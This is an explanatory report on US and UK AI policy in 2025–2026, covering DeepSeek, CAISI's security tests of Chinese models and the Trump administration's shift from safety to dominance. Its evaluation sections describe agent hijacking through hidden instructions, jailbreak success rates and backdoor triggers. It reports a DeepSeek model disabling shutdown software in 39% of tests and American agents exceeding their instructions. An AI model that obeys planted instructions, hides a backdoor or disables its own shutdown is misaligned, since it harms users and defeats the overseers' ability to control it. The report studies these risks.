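R1 was notable mainly for how it learned to reason. Developers had usually started by showing a model many worked solutions, but DeepSeek first tried to do without them. It gave its earlier model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of reasoning and go back over its mistakes, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek showed the model a small set of readable examples before this trial and error. Users could read R1's reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI hid most of the reasoning of its comparable model, o1.

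Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 appeared. According to Transformer, David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In that remark he named no American model that the order's reporting duties had delayed. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a strong model called Kimi K3, and Sacks again argued that America couldn't afford to slow itself down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Biden order had been gone for 18 months by then, so it can hardly explain why a Chinese model was still so close. Sacks could reply that the American lead would have been even smaller under the order, but neither release shows whether that is true.

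### The Select Committee's four charges

On 16 April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked*. They made four charges, and the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

They wrote that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Outsiders can check where an app sends its data, so this charge is relatively easy to test. It shows that the Chinese state could access the conversations, though not that it has.

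The committee reported that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The figure is plausible only for questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, because the Party has no position on most of what people ask a chatbot. The committee said DeepSeek does this through an automated filter on the answers and biases built into the model.

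The third charge was that DeepSeek had copied American models by distillation. The summary by the House Select Committee on the CCP called this "highly likely", but the majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully acquired material. DeepSeek, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately including such text in the final phase of pre-training (the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text), but that denial doesn't cover the other phases.

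The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that are "currently restricted". Some of these may have been legal when DeepSeek bought them, as Amodei had argued about the H800s. A week later, the committee wrote more bluntly in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that the chips had come through shell companies and third-party vendors.

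Only the censorship charge concerns how the model behaves. The others are about the company's servers, training data and suppliers, and none is about whether people can oversee or stop the system. The committee recommended wider export controls, better enforcement, and steps to "address risks from PRC AI models".

### From banning an app to banning a country's AI

By then governments had begun to keep DeepSeek off official devices. The tests of origin they used became broader over time:

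- **A named product.** In January 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state devices, along with several other Chinese apps that he listed by name.
- **A named company.** The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a House bill of February 2025, would cover the app and any successor from its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer.
- **A country.** The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A federal council would publish a list of such systems. A developer could get off the list by showing that it had no such tie, and agencies could make exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

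When risk is judged by a model's country of origin, a developer has to show that its model isn't Chinese, and proof that the model is secure isn't enough to clear it.

### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published tests of DeepSeek's models. It compared R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its results therefore don't cover the app's filters or data collection.

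Two of the security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker hijacks one by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a message in the user's inbox, and getting it to obey them. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, and words a forbidden request so that it gets past the model's training to refuse.

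CAISI also asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The table combines CAISI's summary with the figures that Ticong and Daily Security Review took from the full report.

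| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (best model) |
| Model answers openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers that match misleading Party claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

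On average, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. The security gaps are large, but the political gap is smaller than CAISI's headline figure suggests. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of the Party's misleading narratives as the American models. That fairly describes V3.1 in Chinese, but in English the difference was two or three percentage points.

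Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025), he added that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks". He was talking about control in the sense of denying it to rivals, although his department had measured how easily strangers could take control of an agent. A supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) claimed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", generalizing from three models by one company.

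### Later evaluations

CAISI's next results made that general claim harder to defend. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of political questions. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, roughly as many as those of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers in English agreed with 7%, and those in Spanish and Arabic with hardly any.

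In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, this time only for capability and cost. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then rescaled abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months older, and CAISI (2026) concluded that China was about eight months behind. DeepSeek had claimed to match models only two months old, but it had chosen its own benchmarks, whereas CAISI had committed to its list beforehand. The September finding on price had reversed, with V4 Pro now cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

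CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder objects that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows the lead holding steady, and it suspects CAISI of a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the lead shrinking. According to NDTV, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The three assessments use different tasks and compare different groups of models, so officials can pick the one that shows the trend they want.

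CAISI's July 2026 evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, is the most useful for judging Chinese models as a class. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, in a mock office with email, a calendar and documents, and none worked. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that an automated system kept improving for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, but it never refused requests to develop working exploits step by step when no malicious purpose was stated. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese ones.

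Later that month CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32% on a test of building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76% for the leading American models. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards blocked none of this. By 2026, then, CAISI's concern had moved away from what Chinese models say about Taiwan and toward what people could do with them. It published no political results for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

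### Which of these risks are Chinese

Any model may be vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, some far more often than others, and more capable models weren't always harder to hijack. Any model may also resist being shut down, which is a control problem in the technical sense. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for this. When warned that a shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

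Censorship and access to data do come from Chinese law, but censorship varies a good deal between models by the same company. The China Media Project (2025) found that R1-0528 answered politically sensitive questions with stock phrases from official statements and was more strictly censored than any earlier DeepSeek model. It was also the most secure DeepSeek model in CAISI's September tests, so a developer can tighten political control and security together.

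Sabotage is only suspected. The usual fear is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a coding assistant writing insecure code only for a certain customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the job of looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford pointed out that the September report contains no evidence of a backdoor, malicious code or data theft. Hartford makes open models and has an interest in their reputation, but CAISI's published findings don't contradict him.

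Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without the developer's servers, and this removes some of the risks.

| Risk | Where it comes from | When users run the model themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking and jailbreaking | Weak training, in any country | Remains; the user can add filters, but a malicious user can strip out the refusals |
| Conversations reaching China | Chinese law and servers | Disappears, unless the model has hidden behaviour and a network connection |
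| Censorship by the app's filter | Chinese law | Disappears |
| Censorship trained into the model | Chinese law | Remains |
| Backdoor | Suspected sabotage | Would remain |

Censorship trained into a model is hard to remove. In tests described in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to get rid of the official slant. Self-hosting addresses the committee's best-supported charge, which is about the flow of data. It would not remove a backdoor, though nobody has produced evidence of one. It also doesn't affect the charges about chips and copying, which concern how DeepSeek made the model.

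### The case for judging by origin

A government can order a company within its reach to do things that no test of today's model will reveal. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) bases its warning on the Chinese Communist Party's authority to obtain data from companies in China. The state also affects what outsiders learn about a model. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and said that future findings would go through state databases. American companies also have to obey their government, but that concerns an American agency less than a Swedish one.

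A second reason to ask who built a model, and what they might want, is that tests can easily miss hidden behaviour. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of setting it off. Clark estimates that a thorough search takes about a month per model. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". It compared them with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions to remove.

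The comparison with network equipment is good on cost but weaker on control. Network equipment needs updates from its maker for years, and each update is a new opportunity for sabotage, whereas a downloaded model doesn't change until its user replaces it. On the other hand, engineers can inspect the code in a router, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way.

### The case against

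Judging models by origin directs attention to foreign ones, so equal flaws in domestic models may go unexamined. Hansen (2025) noted that CAISI's September comparison left out xAI's Grok, an American model that had been in the news for producing misinformation and hateful language. An agency that bans Chinese models but installs a badly secured American one is still at risk of hijacking. American models also exceed their instructions, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in British tests reported in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

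A model's origin is also hard to establish once developers build on one another's weights. The American coding company Cursor based its model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder. Cursor's product would pass a test based on the company's nationality but fail one based on where the weights came from. The Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

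Pressure from Beijing may also make a model less dangerous to foreigners. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities in late 2026, after the government proposed to ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure.

On balance, a model's country of origin is a reasonable guide to risks that tests can't measure, but a poor substitute for tests that work. A defence agency has good reason to refuse even a Chinese model with perfect test scores. A shoe shop choosing a customer-service chatbot would learn more from a hijacking test than from the model's origin.

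### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison should match models by type and age. For its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, and the Chinese models without added filters because a self-hosting user would have none. This shows buyers which product is safer to install as it comes. To find out whether Chinese developers train less secure models, CAISI would have to compare open-weight models from both countries with the same filters, or with none. An early 2025 jailbreaking test by Cisco, described in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, included an open-weight American model, Meta's Llama 3.1, alongside R1. CAISI's September comparison set R1, from January 2025, against GPT-5, from August, and resistance to attack can improve a lot in seven months.

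The political questions would have to cover more than one government. A set built from the Chinese Communist Party's claims can detect only that party's influence, so a model that repeated every White House talking point could still get a perfect score. Testers could add questions on which the United States, Russia or the European Union has an official position, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

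Searches for hidden behaviour should include American models, because a spy or a careless supplier of training data could plant a backdoor in them too. These searches also take time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). That is enough time to try known jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, but Clark estimates that a proper search for triggers takes about ten times as long.

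Finally, every model must get the same instructions, since a single sentence can change the result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so 39% may not be the rate in ordinary use.

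## 2025: dominance and innovation replace safety in White House policy

While Congress and the Commerce Department were deciding what risks Chinese models posed, the White House was rewriting its policy on American ones. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to CounselStack. That lettering makes it the 59th item on a list of Biden's actions that Trump cancelled together.

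### "Global AI dominance"

Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He defined "AI" but not "dominance", and named no rival. The word "safe" appears only in the title of the order he had revoked.

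Biden's White House had written of "leadership", and Trump kept the word in the title of his executive order. Only one country can dominate AI, even though several can lead in different parts of it, so a Chinese advance that harms nobody is still a setback for a country whose goal is dominance.

Trump's order took effect mainly through a review. He told three advisers to search everything agencies had done under Biden's order for "obstacles" to dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order did not require the advisers or agencies to weigh how much harm a rule prevented.

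The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) explains the change by saying that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and would stifle private innovation. It gives no example of a product that the order had delayed.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the usual fears about AI, including that it would kill everyone or take everyone's jobs. He wrote that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. On that view, a safety rule that slows American companies is a danger. Andreessen also suspected that some company heads wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Both arguments reappeared in White House policy in 2025, though the resemblance doesn't prove that officials took them from him.

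### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". The transcript is in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

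Vance used "safety" to mean an attitude and a kind of regulation. The dangers he described came from people, not from accidents or AI systems that escape human control. He warned that large companies might use AI to "censor or control users' thoughts", and said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to improve their armies, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He therefore wanted control in the sense of denying AI to rivals, and fewer rules for the companies that build it.

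Vance also told the delegates to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, because the rules may mainly benefit the incumbent. This worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a small one can't, but it doesn't fit the rules that Trump had just revoked very well. Biden's main reporting duty applied only to training runs that a few very rich companies could afford, so most of the "startups and the grad students" Vance promised to protect would have had nothing to report.

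At the end of the fuller *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), Vance grants that some safety concerns remain but says governments should now concentrate on opportunity. He also recalls holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compares AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers theft and misuse but leaves out loss of control, because a sword never acts against the person holding it.

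Deseret News (2025) reports that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. China signed it, although both governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The refusal is weak evidence about safety because the statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, didn't sign it either. Vance's speech is better evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. A supporter at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of European caution.

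### The budget office and the Senate

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced two Biden memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which Trump had given it 60 days to revise. Biden's memorandum on use was titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The new title, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, omitted "risk management" and put "innovation" before "governance". In the title of the memorandum on buying AI, "efficient" acquisition replaced "responsible" acquisition.

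The requirements for government agencies using AI changed less than the terms used to describe them. Biden's budget office had required special precautions for two kinds of AI, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Trump's budget office merged them into one category, "high-impact" AI, dropping the word "safety" from the name. It still required agencies to test such systems before use, assess their effects and ensure that people could oversee them. An agency that wanted to use AI in a hospital, for example, still had to take many of the same steps.

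On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet, and argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by copying European regulation. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, now told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed with David Sacks that the winner of the race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

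Vance's advice to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules also applies when the company asks senators not to impose them. Altman may have changed his mind because he had learned more about how approval would work, or because OpenAI by then had more to lose from delay, and his testimony doesn't show which.

Two weeks later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri recounts that its supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, even though the argument from rivalry had plenty of support in Washington by then.

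### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. In its introduction, Sacks and two other senior advisers wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. The White House (2025) counted more than 90 policy actions in the plan. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte notes in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) that the plan's goals are not binding.

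| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" |
| Dangers | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, AI that evades human control, discrimination, loss of privacy | Defeat in the race, heavy regulation, ideological bias, theft, help with weapons and cyberattacks, unpredictable models, deepfakes |
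| Who must act | Developers of the most powerful models, under legal duties to report; federal agencies | Federal agencies, following recommendations; companies, mainly as partners |
| "Safety" | Part of the first of eight principles | Only in the compound "safety-critical" |
| "Security" | Usually paired with safety as a quality of AI systems; also national security | National security, cybersecurity, and the protection of American AI from theft |
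| China | Not named; Biden hoped to agree common principles even with "competitors" | A maker of censored models, a rival in building power grids, and an influence to counter in standards bodies |
| Innovation | "Responsible" innovation, in one of the eight principles | The first of three pillars, which regulation must not obstruct |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the two documents served different purposes. A president who imposes legal duties has to specify the dangers that justify them, while a strategy can focus on ambitions. Even so, the table shows that the White House narrowed the range of risks it addressed, as well as dropping a word. Its strategy asked for misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to be removed from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to managing AI risks. The strategy also left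 out AI that evades human control.

Much of what engineers call safety is still in the plan under other names. The White House wanted reliable, robust and resilient systems, and preparations for AI failures that might disrupt critical services. It also called for research on three subjects that matter to anyone worried about loss of control:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model
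- control, in the technical sense
- robustness, which here means keeping a model working when somebody attacks it

The White House justified this research by saying that unpredictable behaviour makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake". Experts know in general how language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military research, was to lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

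A general who wants dependable equipment and a researcher who fears losing control of AI could both use the results. But the general may be satisfied once a system performs well in realistic trials, while the researcher also wants to know whether it performs well only because it detects that it is being tested. A programme run to secure dependable equipment could end before anyone answers the researcher's question.

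Outside readers disagreed about how much this part of the plan mattered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw a call for "major investment" in such research as central to the plan. In the American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a writer for the conservative think tank instead listed interpretability among the plan's gaps. The first reading is too generous, since the plan makes only three recommendations on the subject and specifies no funding, but the second overlooks those recommendations.

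### Tests, pathogens and adoption

The White House also asked CAISI to test the most powerful American models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Biden had required developers to report such tests, whereas this plan relied on partnership with them. The plan also gave a new reason for testing, which was that American models are the most advanced, so their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. Tests of American models could therefore provide intelligence about adversaries' future models.

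That gives officials who care only about China a reason to pay for testing, though the reason is stronger for some dangers than for others. By testing whether one model can design a weapon, they learn something about any model of similar ability. They learn less about a Chinese model from testing whether a particular American model deceives its operators, because the two models were trained differently, although the American operators may need that answer more urgently.

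The plan called for testing Chinese models differently, for backdoors, "malign foreign influence", and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Elsewhere, officials wrote of aligning workforce spending with employers' needs and allies' export rules with American ones. They never used "alignment" to mean that a model pursues its developers' goals. "Control" kept both its meanings, as a research subject in one chapter and in "export controls" in another.

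On biology, the plan was stricter than Biden's executive order in one respect. The Trump White House kept Biden's screening of synthetic DNA orders, but also wanted suppliers to verify their customers and "enforcement mechanisms" to replace voluntary promises. This suggests that the administration did not oppose all safety rules, and objected less to rules about weapons than to rules about AI companies.

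The plan also suggests that rules can support innovation. It describes slow adoption as a bigger obstacle to AI than a shortage of good models, and lists distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. Biden had made nearly the same argument in his 2024 memorandum. Both administrations therefore believed that some standards speed up adoption, but they disagreed about which ones and about whether the government should impose them on developers.

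### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It was the fullest official answer so far to Gabriel's question of which values to build into a model. Trump had given the subject one sentence in January, and Vance had made it one of his four main points in February.

Trump told agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for or can readily see those judgements.

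Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". AI researchers had used "existential" for threats to humanity, and securitization theorists study claims that a nation's survival is threatened. Trump applied the word to a threat to a product's accuracy. His examples included a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them.

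Google's Gemini had produced such images in 2024. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. By that account, the episode was also a failure of alignment in Christiano's sense, because the model did something its developers had not intended. Besides any change in their values, the developers needed a better way to make the model do what they meant.

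The two principles can conflict. Suppose a user asks whether employers treat identical job applications differently when the applicants' names suggest different races. To answer truthfully, the model has to report what studies have found. But Trump's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a cautious company might train its model to avoid those subjects. The order gives no test for distinguishing a banned dogma from a research finding that supports it.

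Neutrality is also hard to reconcile with another of the Action Plan's aims, open models "founded on American values". Freedom of speech is one of those values. A model that favours it isn't neutral between the American and Chinese systems, and few Americans would want it to be. But someone has to decide which values count as American and which count as ideology, and in federal purchasing the government now does.

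The order required less than Trump's rhetoric suggested. According to Time, he announced that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality". But the order covered only federal purchases, and in it Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what private models do. Companies could meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, and the budget office could make exceptions for national security systems.

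The budget office issued its guidance that December. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, reports that agencies must obtain each developer's usage policy and a description of the model, and that users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, agencies may also ask about safety filters and tests for bias. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encouraged compliance. The order was aimed at one kind of bias, but it also gave agencies a new reason to collect documents that safety researchers want.

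A developer that breaks its contract and does not fix the breach must pay for the removal of its model. The principles could also affect the models other customers get, since a company may not want to maintain a separate one for the government.

### Whether dropping the rules made the country safer

The administration thought that Biden's approach burdened innovators, encouraged censorship and guarded against uncertain harms. Vance complained in Paris that governments tend to be "too risk averse" about new technology. No AI system had caused a catastrophe by then, so the worst fears were unproven. But five months later the White House wrote that the most powerful models might soon create new risks involving weapons and cyberattacks, and that nobody could fully explain how they behave. If nobody can predict what a system will do, that is a reason to test it and doesn't show that the danger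 is small.

The complaint about burdens is stronger as a prediction than as a description, because Biden's reporting duties did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. In the July Action Plan, the White House worded the complaint more carefully than it had in the January fact sheet. It wrote that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which comes close to admitting that the order itself was not one. Reporting would plausibly have led to licensing, since Altman had asked for licences and California's legislature had passed SB 1047. Revoking the order removed that possibility, along with the government's legal means of learning what the largest developers were finding in their tests.

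The worry about censorship also has some basis. Anyone who writes a rule against harmful or misleading answers has to decide which answers count, and a government could use that power against its critics. The same objection applies equally to a rule against "ideological dogmas". That rule is less dangerous because it covers only federal purchases, but it still isn't neutral.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the policy fails by its own standard, national security. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for a nation's security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. He expects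 AI without oversight to give adversaries better tools for hacking and propaganda in the near term, and later to help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, he expects countries to rush into using systems they can't control.

Abiri argues that a lead won't last because AI capabilities spread fast. But fast spread also limits what American rules can achieve. If a Chinese company can match an American model within months and publish the weights, a test that applies only to American companies delays the danger only by those months. Rules work better where something physical is scarce. Someone with a stolen or foreign model still has to obtain the DNA to make a pathogen, so screening DNA orders helps regardless of which model gave the advice. Abiri lists such screening among the protections that deregulation dismantles, but the Action Plan would have strengthened it.

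He is more persuasive in arguing that regulation need not slow innovation much, though part of his evidence comes from other industries. He credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Delay matters more in AI, because a model may be out of date in months, whereas a car model sells for years, but some delay may still be acceptable. Epoch AI estimated the American lead at seven months, and Clark estimated that a thorough search for hidden behaviour takes one month. If both are right, holding back a release for that search would use up about a seventh of the lead, and probably less, because the developer can work on its next model in the meantime.

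Few officials put in writing the extreme belief that Abiri describes. The Action Plan kept tests for weapons and cyberattacks, protection against theft, and research on control. His criticism applies best to the plan's failure to require developers to act on the results of those tests. If CAISI found that a new model deceived its operators, the company could still release it under the plan.

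## Safety institutes become security and standards bodies

The Action Plan put CAISI in charge of testing American and Chinese models, seven weeks after the institute was renamed from the AI Safety Institute. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The United States replaced it with "standards and innovation", and the two institutes' tasks then diverged.

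### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would assess advanced models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

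Ten days later, Kyle tried to reconcile these claims by telling Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). But Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle may have dropped that pledge without ending much existing work.

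The Center for AI Policy worried instead that the government's list of harms left out systems that malfunction, because every harm on it, from biological weapons to fraud, had a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring an aircraft's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. Kyle partly met this objection in his statement to Parliament, where he warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

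The institute's later work supports him. Its first grant fund, described in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered researchers up to £200,000 for projects that included "oversight and control of these highly capable systems". That is control in the technical sense. In December 2025 the institute published results from two years of testing, which Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises:

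- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years before.
- Some systems beat PhD-level researchers on tests of knowledge in biology and chemistry.
- The institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system, but finding a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of forbidden request now took them several hours instead of minutes.
- Early signs of abilities linked to autonomy appeared, though only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model behaved harmfully of its own accord.

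Kyle did not mention China in any of this, although DeepSeek had released R1 weeks earlier. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", and that he had told the institute to test models of any origin. He used the language of rivalry in wanting the "democratic world" to keep its lead in AI, but he did not treat a model as suspect because of its country of origin.

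### New instructions for American researchers

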